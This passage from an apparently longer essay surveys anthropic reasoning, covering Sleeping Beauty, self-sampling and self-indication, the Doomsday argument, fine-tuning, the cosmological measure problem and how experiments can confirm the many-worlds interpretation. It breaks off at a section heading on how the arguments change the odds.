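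Others who answer 1/3 think that she does learn something, namely that she is awake *today*. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream each morning before the researchers decide whether to wake her. While dreaming, she doesn't know the day or the result of the toss, so she gives a credence of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: heads or tails, on Monday or Tuesday. Waking rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves her with a credence of 1/3 in each of the other three. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, instead imagines a prince who might or might not meet Beauty awake. If he visits on a random day, he is half as likely to find her awake after heads as after tails, so finding her awake lowers his credence in heads to 1/3.

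A defender of 1/2 can answer that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep, and that Beauty doesn't dream in the original problem. Ackermans replies that Beauty's credence would then depend on something besides her evidence. I doubt this will end the debate, but it challenges Lewis's view, and Ackermans reports that most published positions favor 1/3.

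The right answer may also depend on what Beauty uses her credence for. If she bets on heads at every waking, odds based on 1/3 will make her break even in the long run. If the researchers count only one bet per experiment, odds based on 1/2 will do so. *Against Self-Location* (2024) isolates the "pure" form of self-locating uncertainty, in which a person knows everything about the world except which person they are or which moment it is, and argues that rationality never settles what these credences should be. On this view, 1/2 and 1/3 serve different purposes and neither is a mistake.

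### Two rules for counting observers

Cosmologists face the same choice when they compare theories with different numbers of observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we reason as if someone had picked us at random from all the observers in the world who belong to a chosen group, called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we also favor worlds with more observers like us, in proportion to their number. If n observers have exactly our evidence and the reference class contains N observers, the rules are:

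self-sampling: posterior ∝ prior × n/N

self-indication: posterior ∝ prior × n

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If we count each of Beauty's wakings as an observer and include only those wakings in the reference class, self-sampling gives her 1/2 and self-indication gives her 1/3.

Suppose two theories have equal priors. On the small theory, you are the only observer in the universe. On the large theory, 1,000 observers have exactly your evidence and another 999,000 have different evidence.

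| Rule | Odds, small to large | Posterior of the large theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, class of observers with exactly your evidence | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-sampling, class of all observers | 1 to 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Self-indication | 1 to 1,000 | 0.999 |

The same evidence and priors therefore support almost any credence in the large theory, depending on the rule. With self-sampling, the result also depends on the reference class. If the class includes everyone, the large theory implies that only one observer in 1,000 has your evidence, so your evidence counts heavily against it. Self-indication avoids this dependence because the size of the class cancels out. A class of a million multiplies the large theory's weight by a million, but only a thousandth of the class has your evidence, so the net factor is 1,000.

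### The presumptuous philosopher and the Doomsday argument

Bostrom devised the best-known objection to self-indication, which *the unpresumptuous philosopher* quotes and tries to answer. In his thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. If they ran it anyway and the result favored the first theory by a billion to one, the philosopher would still favor the second by a thousand to one, which most people find absurd.

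*The unpresumptuous philosopher* replies that the alternative is no less extreme. If the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and a million times after tails, someone who follows self-indication is nearly certain of tails on waking, and returns to a credence of 1/2 on learning that this is the first waking. Someone who follows Lewis has a credence of 1/2 on waking, but becomes nearly certain of heads on learning the same thing. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to the extreme confidence, but it doesn't show that such confidence in a theory of physics is justified.

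Self-sampling leads to the *Doomsday argument*, which purports to show that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* traces it to several people who found it independently, including Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott. The argument uses our birth rank, which is our place in the order in which humans are born. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, according to Janssen. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that other evidence gives the smaller total a credence of 1 percent. If we are equally likely to have any birth rank, our particular rank is 1,000 times more likely if the total is 200 billion. Taking our rank into account therefore changes the odds on the smaller total from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and raises its credence from 1 percent to 91 percent, with no new information about dangers such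 as wars, diseases or asteroids.

Self-indication cancels this shift exactly, because it starts by favoring the larger total by a factor of 1,000. Restricting the reference class to people with exactly our evidence also removes the shift, since all of them have our birth rank on either theory. But that restriction brings back the problem of the astronomers. If the class includes only people who read 2.7 degrees, everyone in it gets that reading whatever the true temperature is, so the reading is not evidence about the temperature. Someone who relies on self-sampling therefore needs a class wide enough for observations to count as evidence but narrow enough to block the Doomsday argument, and nobody has found an uncontroversial reason for choosing a particular class.

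### The dispute over typicality

Some physicists doubt that we should reason as if we were random members of any class. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine a theory that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. If there were 1,000 of them for each of us, a random intelligent being in the solar system would have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human. But it would be ridiculous to reject the theory for that reason without looking at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this mistake a "selection fallacy", because no physical process picked us from a pool of humans and Jovians. They would judge a theory only by the probability it gives that our full data occur at least once in the universe.

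They test this approach on a model universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, all red on one theory and only ten red on another, and we see red. If each cycle has an even chance of containing observers, someone almost certainly sees red on both theories, so the Bayes factor is about 1. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the probability that anyone sees red is about 95 times higher on the all-red theory. On this approach, our observation is strong evidence for the all-red theory if observers are rare and almost no evidence if they are common.

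Page objects that we know that we ourselves see red, which is more than knowing that someone does. If we treat ourselves as typical of all the observers, the probability of seeing red is 1 on the all-red theory and 0.01 on the other, so the Bayes factor is 100 no matter how common observers are. Page agrees that nothing selected us but denies that this matters, because nothing selects one branch in many-worlds either, and people still calculate as if something did. Page also warns that Hartle and Srednicki's approach would unfairly favor multiverse theories, since a theory on which everything happens somewhere would fit all data perfectly.

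*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) extends the objection to ordinary laboratories. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.999 under one theory and 0.001 under another. If 10,000 laboratories run the experiment, at least one will almost certainly get the result under either theory. Building more laboratories would then make the experiment less informative, which can't be right. Hartle and Srednicki can answer this objection for laboratories on Earth, because they count everything we know as data, including which laboratory we are in. Their answer fails only if the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of that laboratory, which is the kind of universe in dispute.

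Page seems right that some assumption of typicality is necessary if observations are to count as evidence in such a universe. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) similarly argues that scientists in general have to assume that their repeated measurements are typical of what they are studying, although this could be false. That assumption is much weaker than assuming that humans are typical of all intelligent beings, and Hartle and Srednicki's example shows why the stronger assumption is suspect. Self-indication handles both cases well. Under it, the Jovians have no effect, because they don't change the number of observers with our evidence, and the Bayes factor for the red cycles is still 100. But anyone who adopts self-indication for these reasons also has to accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

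In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle propose using data to test each theory together with an explicit assumption about which observers we are typical of. On the theory with ten red cycles, for example, red is much more probable if we are typical only of observers who see red than if we are typical of everyone. They acknowledge that this is trivial, but it illustrates a problem with the proposal. The narrowest class always fits best, but it also makes our observations least useful for comparing theories. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) similarly finds that assuming typicality doesn't always give the highest likelihood. Srednicki and Hartle's proposal does at least require authors to state which class they used, which has the same advantage as stating a prior.

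### Fine-tuning and the inverse gambler's fallacy

The choice of rule matters less for one famous argument for the multiverse. Many physicists think life could not exist if certain constants of nature were slightly different. Suppose only one in a million universes with randomly assigned constants would permit life. Life would then have had a one-in-a-million chance if there were only one universe, but would almost certainly exist somewhere if there were many millions. Our existence therefore seems to be strong evidence for many universes.

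The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White argued that inferring many universes from the fact that ours permits life commits the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. Someone walks into a casino, sees a roll of double six, and concludes that the players must have been rolling for a long time. This is a mistake, because earlier rolls don't affect the chance of double six on this one. Likewise, they argued, other universes don't affect the chance that *this* universe permits life.

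One reply is that the visitor to the casino could have seen a different roll, while we could not have seen a lifeless universe. If the casino kept you asleep and woke you only when some pair of dice landed on double six, you should suspect on waking that there had been many rolls. But if the casino assigned you to one table and would wake you only for a double six there, you would learn nothing about the number of other tables. The dispute is therefore about whether we should think of ourselves as tied to one particular universe that might have been lifeless.

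In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) find that the leading approaches to self-locating evidence all count life in our universe as evidence for a multiverse, at least in an idealized setting. Suppose one hypothesis posits a single universe and another posits 1,000, each with a one-in-a-million chance of life. Under self-indication, the Bayes factor is 1,000 because the expected number of observers is 1,000 times higher with 1,000 universes. Under self-sampling, with a class of observers like us, the Bayes factor depends on the probability that any such observers exist. That probability is about one in a thousand with 1,000 universes and one in a million with one, so the factor is again almost exactly 1,000. The rules give clearly different results only when there are so many universes that life is nearly certain somewhere. With ten million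 universes, the factor is ten million under self-indication but only about one million under self-sampling.

Isaacs and colleagues also prove two theorems that any updating rule meeting a few reasonable conditions will shift probability in the same direction. This makes the charge of fallacy much harder to defend, although a critic could still reject one of the conditions. But the theorems don't show that the multiverse is probable. If the evidence multiplies a hypothesis's odds by 1,000, prior odds of one in a million rise to only one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million chance of life was also itself an assumption about how constants vary.

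### Rare life and many histories

In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, Baxter (2026) applies similar reasoning to many-worlds. In this argument, a history is a complete account of how a world unfolds, including which stars form and whether life begins. If only a tiny fraction of possible histories contain life and only one history is real, life's existence is surprising. If many histories are real, as in many-worlds, life can be unlikely in any one of them but still almost certain to exist somewhere.

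Many-worlds helps explain life if the obstacle is an improbable sequence of chemical accidents, because the accidents can happen in some branches. It may not help if the obstacle is the constants of nature, because the branches ordinarily share the same constants. Baxter also concedes that a cosmological multiverse or an infinite ordinary universe would supply just as many chances for life, so the argument supports many histories in general more directly than it supports many-worlds.

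Nobody knows whether life is rare. The lack of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations is weak evidence that it is, since life could be common without producing technology we can detect. Baxter models the number of separate origins of life in one history as a random number with a small average, λ. If λ is 0.01, a history that contains any life has about a 99.5 percent chance of containing just one origin. Rare life would explain why we seem to be alone whether one history is real or many, so our apparent solitude supports the argument only by making its assumption that life is rare more plausible.

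The most serious objection is to what Baxter counts as evidence, which is that life exists somewhere in reality, not that a typical observer would find it. This is close to the approach that Page criticized in Hartle and Srednicki, and it has the same drawback, since any theory on which everything possible happens would predict that evidence perfectly. Baxter recognizes that low-weight branches might make such evidence too easy to account for, and answers that branch weights determine what a typical observer should expect but may not explain why there are observers at all. That distinction seems hard to maintain. If we ignore branch weights here, it isn't clear why we should use them when many-worlds has to account for the results of ordinary experiments.

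### Infinite universes and the measure problem

All these calculations assume that we can count observers, or at least say what fraction of them have our evidence. In an infinite universe we often can't. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third seem to be even. Both lists include every whole number, so the fraction depends on the order in which we count.

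Cosmologists meet this problem in models of eternal inflation, in which new bubble universes keep forming forever. They can count up to some time and then let that time increase, but the answer depends on how they do this. Suppose the number of bubbles doubles every billion years, and each bubble produces one early civilization after a billion years and one late civilization after ten billion. Counting bubble by bubble gives one early civilization for each late one. But if we count all the civilizations that have arisen by a given date, the early ones outnumber the late ones by 2⁹, or 512, to 1, because most bubbles are too young to have produced a late civilization. Choosing a later date gives the same ratio, because the number of bubbles keeps doubling.

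A rule for assigning fractions in an infinite universe is called a *measure*, and the *measure problem* is that known physics doesn't determine which one to use. Self-sampling can't give a likelihood without a measure. Self-indication has a worse problem, because it would favor, by an infinite factor, any theory with infinitely many observers like us over any theory with finitely many.

*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* suggests discarding a measure, like any other part of a theory, if its predictions fail. It rejects a measure that counts everything up to a fixed time on local clocks, because young bubbles would be so numerous that typical observers would have formed by random fluctuations in a very early universe. This is a sensible way to eliminate bad measures, but several could survive. If an author's credence in the multiverse depends on a likelihood, it therefore also depends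 on which measure the author chose.

### Attempts at testable predictions

Weinberg's limit on the cosmological constant, above which galaxies could not form, is the most successful prediction of this kind. The multiverse can also explain why the constant isn't vastly smaller than it is. Janssen compares its values in different bubbles to darts thrown at a board whose center represents zero. Very few would land that much closer to the center.

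The match isn't perfect, because if all values up to Weinberg's limit were equally probable, only about 1 percent would be as small as the measured one. Janssen acknowledges this gap and suggests that a more careful choice of conditions might close it. For example, counting galaxies instead of asking only whether any can form would give less weight to values near the limit. This refinement is reasonable, but people made such choices partly after they knew the measured value, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

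Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, tries to use the multiverse to predict things we don't know yet. Sandora starts by assuming that life needs something specific, such as a certain kind of starlight or a certain ratio of carbon to oxygen. Sandora then estimates how many observers universes with different constants would contain, and calculates the probability that a random observer would see values like ours. If that probability is tiny, the values we see count against the multiverse and that assumption both being true. Later discoveries about what life needs could then count for or against the multiverse.

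The results depend heavily on these assumptions. With one set of requirements, the probability of seeing a strength of gravity like ours was 0.12. It fell to 0.0097 when Sandora took into account how efficiently galaxies form stars, and rose to 0.19 when he also assumed that asteroids delivered the ingredients for life. In a larger test, Sandora tried 34,074 combinations of requirements. For each combination, he recorded the lowest of nine probabilities, of which six were for constants and three were for local conditions such as the mass of our star. The median of these lowest probabilities was 7 in a million, and only 1.4 percent of them were above 0.1.

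The 0.1 threshold is strict, because if the nine probabilities were independent, at least one would fall below 0.1 more than 60 percent of the time even if the multiverse and the assumptions were all correct. But a median of 7 in a million is far too low for chance to explain, so most of the combinations do conflict with the multiverse as Sandora models it.

This makes the test potentially informative. Suppose that every combination is equally likely to be the true one if there is no multiverse, but that the true one must be among the 1.4 percent if there is. Finding it there would then favor the multiverse by a factor of about 70. But nobody has a good reason to treat the combinations as equally likely, so this figure only roughly indicates how much such a discovery could matter.

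Sandora finds that the multiverse fits badly with "flexible" grand unified theories, which combine three of the forces of nature. Adding such a theory lowered the smallest probability for a favored combination from 0.2 to less than one in a trillion. The multiverse also fits badly with frequent destruction of life by exploding stars. If supernovae ruined even a tenth of planetary systems in our galaxy, the probability of seeing a galactic density like ours would be about 0.004. Astronomers could eventually find out whether supernovae do this much damage.

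A failed prediction would not necessarily refute the multiverse, because the calculations also assume that we are typical observers and that the constants follow particular distributions across universes. Sandora reports that changing the distributions affects the results less than changing the requirements for life, and describes many of the estimates as "back of the envelope". For now, the work gives little reason to raise or lower one's credence in the multiverse, but it identifies discoveries that should change that credence.

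## Updating between theories that predict the same data: many-worlds

Like the cosmological multiverse, many-worlds implies that other observers see results different from ours. But quantum mechanics already gives every branch a weight, which seems to provide many-worlds with a measure. If we are justified in treating branch weights as probabilities, ordinary experiments support many-worlds exactly as much as they support its closest rivals. Otherwise, they seem to support it either overwhelmingly or not at all.

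### The measurement problem and the main answers to it

A physicist who measures an electron's spin along some direction always finds one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines both. If the detector also obeys the Schrödinger equation, the measurement puts it into a superposition of reading "up" and reading "down", and anyone who then looks at it enters the superposition as well. The *measurement problem* is to explain why people nevertheless only ever see one reading.

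The superposition does not just describe our ignorance of whether the electron was up or down all along, although that would be the simplest explanation. Wallace (2026) explains why in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*. When physicists fire carbon atoms at a barrier with two slits, the probability that an atom reaches a given spot is not the sum of the probabilities for each slit. Suppose the amplitude for reaching the spot is 0.1 through one slit and −0.1 through the other. With only one slit open, the probability is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. With both open, the amplitudes cancel and no atoms arrive there. Ignorance about which slit an atom used could not produce this effect, which physicists call interference.

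Large objects don't visibly interfere, because the air and light around them quickly record what they are doing. This process, called decoherence, leaves the "up" and "down" parts of the state evolving separately, each like an ordinary world. According to many-worlds, both parts are real, so a person who looks at the detector becomes two people, each of whom sees one definite result.

The main rivals either add something to the theory or deny that the quantum state describes the world.

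| Theory | What happens in a measurement | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch | Those of standard quantum mechanics |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles with definite positions produce one outcome | The same, on the usual assumption about where the particles start |
| Spontaneous collapse | The quantum state randomly jumps to one outcome | Slightly different |
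| QBism | An agent revises expectations about future experiences | The same |

Physicists use the word "collapse" in two ways. It can mean dropping the "down" part of the state from later calculations after seeing "up", a common shortcut that is harmless because the two parts no longer interfere. Collapse theories instead treat collapse as a physical event. In the best-known one, proposed by GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber in 1986, each particle collapses about once in 300 million years, so a single electron can stay in a superposition almost indefinitely. But a detector contains so many particles that one of them collapses almost at once, which gives the whole detector a definite reading.

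### Automatic confirmation

Suppose Alice measures the spins of ten electrons, each with a branch weight of 1/2 for "up" and 1/2 for "down", and writes down the sequence of results. On a one-world theory with the usual chances, the probability of any particular sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. On many-worlds, all 1,024 sequences occur, so the probability that somebody sees the one she wrote down is 1. If she uses these two numbers as her likelihoods, the Bayes factor is 1,024 in favor of many-worlds, whichever sequence she saw.

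Something has clearly gone wrong, because after 30 measurements the factor would exceed a billion, and someone who began with odds of one in a billion would then find many-worlds about as likely as not. Bradley (2010) points out in *Confirmation in a Branching World* that people in ancient times could have gained overwhelming evidence for many-worlds just by thinking of it and watching the weather. Starting with a lower prior doesn't help much. Wilson (2014) notes in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* that branching happens so often that only an arbitrarily low prior would be safe, which amounts to ruling out many-worlds without evidence.

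Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, calls this way of updating "naive conditionalization". It also stops Alice from learning anything about the branch weights. If two branching theories give "up" different weights, every sequence of results still occurs under both, so the Bayes factor between them is always 1. Greaves adds that anyone who gives a branching theory any credence, however small, needs a better rule, because otherwise every result would count against every one-world theory that did not predict it with certainty.

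### Using branch weights as likelihoods

The remedy is to ask how probable it was that Alice herself would see the sequence, as opposed to someone in some branch. Most defenders of many-worlds answer with the branch weight:

P(I see E | many-worlds) = total weight of the branches where E occurs

Each sequence of ten results has a weight of 1/1,024, which is also its probability under the one-world theory. The Bayes factor is now 1, so Alice's odds don't change. The same holds for any experiment in which the one-world theory's chances match the branch weights.

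With this rule, evidence can also count against a branching theory. Suppose Alice measures 100 electrons and finds that 70 are "up". She is considering two versions of many-worlds, which disagree about how the electrons were prepared. One gives "up" a weight of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.7. The Bayes factor in favor of 0.7 is

(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,700

If she began with equal credence in the two versions, her credence in the 0.5 version falls to about 0.0003. The data would favor a one-world theory with a chance of 0.7 over the 0.5 version by the same factor. So under this rule, she can use data to test quantum mechanics in the normal way, but the data don't change the ratio of her credences in many-worlds and an equivalent one-world theory.

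The argument now depends on whether people are justified in using the rule. The fact that it gives the answer physicists want is not enough to justify it.

### Arguments for the rule

Bradley traces the mistake in naive conditionalization to its treatment of how we obtain evidence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. After tails, they put one big ball and one small ball in an urn. After heads, they put in a single ball and toss another coin to decide its size. You then get a small ball from the urn. If it came through a hole too narrow for big balls, you were certain to get a small ball after tails but had only an even chance after heads, so the small ball favors tails by 2 to 1. If you drew at random, the probability of getting a small ball was 1/2 either way, so you have learned nothing about the first toss.

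In the same way, Alice's evidence is that "up" occurred in *her* branch. Naive conditionalization treats "up" as something she was bound to see if it occurred anywhere, and it would treat "down" the same way if she saw "down". But she can see only one branch, so she could not have been bound to see both results. Bradley concludes that she should consider herself equally likely to be in either of two equal branches.

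Wilson accepts the conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. Alice's place among the branches might not favor both results with certainty and still not be random, since she could have a 99 percent probability of being in the "up" branch. Bradley fills the gap with Elga's principle that people should give equal credence to being any of several identical observers. That works badly for many-worlds, because it would require equal credences even when the branch weights are unequal. Wilson appeals instead to symmetry: two branches of equal weight offer no reason to expect one over the other. (Bradley thinks this reasoning also supports the answer 1/2 for Sleeping Beauty. Wilson disagrees, because a coin toss decides how often Beauty wakes but no chance event decides whether many-worlds is true.)

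This justifies the rule for Alice's ten electrons but not for the version with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, try to cover both cases. They argue that in the short time after the detector has registered a result but before Alice looks, there is a version of her in each branch, and neither knows which branch she is in. They assume that her credences about one detector should not depend on what happens to anything else.

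Suppose two detectors respond to the same electron, and the two branches have equal weight. In one branch the first detector shows a heart and the second a club. In the other, they show a diamond and a spade. Now imagine that someone had wired the second detector the other way around, so that the heart appeared with the spade and the diamond with the club. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rewiring the second detector should not change Alice's credence that the first shows a heart.
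2. Her credence that the second shows a spade should also be the same under both wirings, since that detector still shows a spade in a branch of the same weight and only its relation to the first detector has changed.
3. Under the new wiring, the heart and the spade appear in the same branch, so these two credences are equal.
4. They must therefore be equal under the original wiring too, where the heart and the spade appear in different branches. Each branch gets a credence of 1/2.

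If the branches had unequal weights, the rewiring would move the spade to a branch with a different weight, and the second step would fail. Sebens and Carroll handle such cases by dividing heavier branches until all the branches have equal weight. If "up" has a weight of 2/3 and "down" has a weight of 1/3, a further measurement somewhere else can split the "up" branch into two branches of weight 1/3. Alice should then assign a credence of 1/3 to each of the three branches, which gives "up" a total credence of 2/3.

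Assigning credences by counting branches has several problems. The count can change for irrelevant reasons. In one of Sebens and Carroll's examples, Bob measures a second particle only if Alice's particle was "up". His measurement turns one "up" branch and one "down" branch into two "up" branches and one "down" branch. If Alice counted branches, her credence in "up" would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 because of what Bob did to a different particle. Counting also conflicts with experiments. Suppose "up" has a branch weight of 0.9 and occurs in 90 of 100 measurements. Branch weights make that sequence about 10¹⁶ times more probable than equal credence in "up" and "down" would. There is also no precise number of branches to count, since, as Wallace notes, a more detailed description can turn 100 branches into 10,000.

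Greaves takes a different route, which does not require Alice to be uncertain. Even if Alice knows that every outcome will occur, she may still have to choose between an option that leads to disaster in the "up" branch and one that leads to disaster in the "down" branch. The physicist David Deutsch and then Wallace argued that a rational person would count each branch in proportion to its weight, just as a gambler counts each outcome in proportion to its chance. Greaves argues that anyone who accepts this for decisions should also accept it for beliefs. On her rule, if Alice has a credence of 0.4 in many-worlds and there are two outcomes of equal weight, she assigns 0.2 to many-worlds combined with each outcome, and then updates on what she sees in the usual way.

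Greaves's argument is explicitly conditional on the claim about decisions, which many philosophers reject. Dawid and Thebault (2014), for instance, argue that the decision-theoretic approach is not empirically viable. Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, defend an account of testing that covers branching theories without assuming that any of them is true. Avoiding that assumption matters because experimental statistics are much of the evidence for quantum mechanics itself, and assuming many-worlds to explain why they count as evidence would be circular.

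### Objections from Kent and Adlam

Sebens and Carroll's argument depends on a moment when Alice doesn't know which branch she is in. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, disputes this. The mathematics doesn't settle the matter, because physicists can write the same state either as one Alice facing a detector in a superposition or as two Alices facing detectors with definite readings. If there is only one Alice until she looks, nobody is uncertain about which Alice she is. Sebens and Carroll choose the second description and acknowledge that this is an assumption.

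That assumption is important. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, also considers the possibility of uncertainty after the measurement but before the observation essential to testing a branching theory. If Alice saw the result at the moment of branching, she would have no such period of uncertainty. Sebens and Carroll call this case tricky.

Kent's broader objection is that calling something a weight does not make it relevant to what people should believe. *One world versus many* (Kent 2009) uses simple invented multiverses to argue that branch weights could exist and have no role in decisions or in testing theories. For example, a computer program might copy a simulated world whenever someone inside it makes a measurement, and store the number 0.9 beside one copy and 0.1 beside the other, but never use either number. The inhabitants would have no clear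 reason to expect to end up in the copy marked 0.9.

Suppose that many-worlds is true and that "up" has a weight of 0.5. After 100 measurements, some branches will certainly have 70 or more "up" results. Physicists in those branches who follow the rule correctly will be misled into favoring a weight of 0.7 over the true weight by at least 3,700 to 1. These branches have a total weight of only about 0.00004, but that is reassuring only if low weight means low probability, which is the point in dispute. On a one-world theory, such a run would have a chance of about 0.00004 and would probably never happen to anyone in the experiment.

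Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that Kent's worries apply to one-world theories too. They have a point, because if someone asks why we should expect events with high chances, we can say only that such events usually happen or that they probably will, and the second answer uses the idea of probability again. This weakens Kent's objection but doesn't remove it, since in a one-world theory the likely outcome is usually the only one that occurs, whereas in many-worlds the unlikely ones occur as well.

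*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (Adlam, 2015) argues that no experiment could confirm many-worlds over any theory that allows the same result. Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin, which can come out "up" or "down". If many-worlds is true, she knows beforehand that both results will occur, so when she sees "up" she learns only which branch she is in. Adlam relies on the *relevance-limiting thesis*, which holds that evidence purely about one's own place in the world should never change one's credences about the world as a whole. Seeing "up" therefore gives Alice no reason to raise her credence in many-worlds.

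Adlam defends the thesis partly by pointing to a problem with rules that violate it. Suppose you have a credence of one in a million that someone is repeatedly duplicating your brain. If you treat every possible copy as a separate possibility with the same starting weight, then after 20 doublings, which would produce about a million copies, your credence would rise to about 1/2. With further doublings it would approach 1, even though you had seen nothing unusual. Adlam thinks Greaves's rule has the same defect, but that rule divides a fixed total among the branches. Twenty measurements with two outcomes each create about a million branches, and their weights still add up to 1, so branching by itself leaves Alice's credence in many-worlds unchanged.

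The thesis would also cause problems outside quantum mechanics, because astronomers in a vast enough universe could no longer treat their reading of 2.7 degrees as evidence. Anyone who thinks astronomers do learn from that reading has a reason to reject the thesis.

Another of Adlam's objections concerns which observer the evidence is about, and uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Someone divides 100 women into groups of 95 and 5, and tosses a coin to decide which group to call "Heads". If you learn that Liz is in Heads, you should be 95 percent confident that Heads is the larger group, but you learn nothing from being told only that one of the women in Heads is in Heads. Similarly, Alice learns something from her result only if she can identify herself without mentioning it. Before the measurement, nothing seems to single out one of the future Alices. But afterwards each Alice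 can refer to herself as the person having *this* thought, and Adlam accepts that such a thought has a definite place among the branches. The objection is therefore much stronger against accounts that require uncertainty before the measurement than against Sebens and Carroll's.

### Whether many-worlds can explain the Born rule

In July 2026, Adlam and Barandes argued that no justification for treating branch weights as probabilities can succeed. They say the Born rule could only be a basic axiom of many-worlds, a consequence of its other axioms, or something we learn directly from experience.

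They reject the first because the axioms of many-worlds describe only the quantum state and how it changes. Branches, detectors and observers emerge later, through decoherence, so the axioms contain nothing that could be assigned a probability. They compare this to deriving the existence of tables from chemistry and then adding an axiom that all tables are yellow. Defenders could make branches part of the basic theory, but they could then no longer claim that many-worlds needs no extra machinery.

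This may show less than Adlam and Barandes think. A law connecting branch weights to rational credences would be unusual, but it isn't obviously impossible. It would lower the prior of many-worlds, but not to zero. They also object that scientists could no longer compare theories if anyone could add a rule about what to believe. But one-world theories with chances also need a principle linking chance to credence, so a critic would have to explain why that principle is more acceptable. Adlam and Barandes would probably say that the chance principle applies to many kinds of theory, whereas the many-worlds law would mention amplitudes specifically.

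Deriving the Born rule is difficult because a conclusion about probabilities can't follow from premises that don't mention them. Sebens and Carroll avoid this problem by adding a principle about credences, and their argument then relies on a symmetry between branches. Adlam and Barandes reply, as they did about the jar of marbles, that a symmetry can guide credences only if it belongs to a process that selects the outcome. In many-worlds, no process selects one branch as the real one.

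They make a similar reply to Deutsch and Wallace's argument from rational decisions. If Alice asks why she should be rational in the recommended way, the natural answer is that she will probably do better, but that answer relies on probability, which has yet to be explained. In some branches, people who always ignore good advice prosper, and we can't dismiss those branches as improbable without assuming the Born rule. Threatening Alice with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, doesn't help either, because the loss isn't certain if in some branches the bookmaker unexpectedly fails to make the bets.

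The remaining option is to argue that the Born rule will keep working because it has worked so far. Suppose 90 of Alice's last 100 results were "up". If she makes ten more measurements, all 1,024 possible sequences occur under many-worlds, just as they would if only 10 of her results had been "up". Adlam and Barandes accept that learning from experience can also fail in a single world. But a single world could be regular enough for it to succeed, whereas under many-worlds it is certain to fail for some of Alice's successors.

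The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a possible answer by comparing branches to separate islands with different regularities. He thinks it would arguably be irrational to assume that our island is irregular unless strong evidence forced us to. That seems right about our branch's past, but it is less clear that it helps with the future, when our branch will split into many.

Adlam and Barandes admit they can't rule out another way to justify the rule. They also say the same reasoning probably applies to the simulation argument, the cosmological multiverse and the problem of choosing priors. A reader may see this as a sign of how deep the problem is, or as a reason to distrust the argument, since it casts doubt on so much besides many-worlds.

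### Whether many-worlds has an adequate rival

Wallace, writing in August 2026, defends many-worlds by arguing that our best physics already implies it. Modern physicists apply quantum mechanics to detectors as well as atoms and give measurement no special role. They have little choice, because lasers and many other instruments work by quantum principles. Wallace argues that if we take this theory to describe the world and add nothing to it, it implies that the world has branches.

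Rivals to many-worlds need to do as well as the theory they would replace, and Wallace argues that none does. Bohmian mechanics and the main collapse theories reproduce quantum predictions for slow particles when there is no electromagnetic radiation. But most quantum predictions rely to some degree on quantum field theory, which covers light and fast particles, and Wallace knows of no satisfactory way to extend either rival to it. He argues that QBism can't yet make sense of even standard predictions about particular materials, such as that helium-3 becomes superfluid at a lower temperature than helium-4.

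If this is correct, Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds have a Bayes factor of 1 only where Bohmian mechanics makes predictions. Its supporters can point out that a theory isn't refuted by data it doesn't yet cover, and Wallace acknowledges some interesting preliminary work on extending Bohmian mechanics. He also leaves open other alternatives to many-worlds. Physicists might find that quantum mechanics fails for large objects, or they might accept a reading on which there are no facts independent of a perspective.

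Wallace does not answer Adlam and Barandes in detail in his chapter. He treats branch weights as the objective probabilities of quantum mechanics, and notes that philosophers have never agreed about what objective probabilities are in other theories either. He also objects to rejecting a successful theory on philosophical grounds, and compares this to rejecting relativity because it conflicts with a view about the passage of time. The comparison is only partly fair, because Adlam and Barandes say that many-worlds loses much of its empirical content without the Born rule. If they are right, the theory Wallace defends would not be the successful one.

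### How the arguments change the odds

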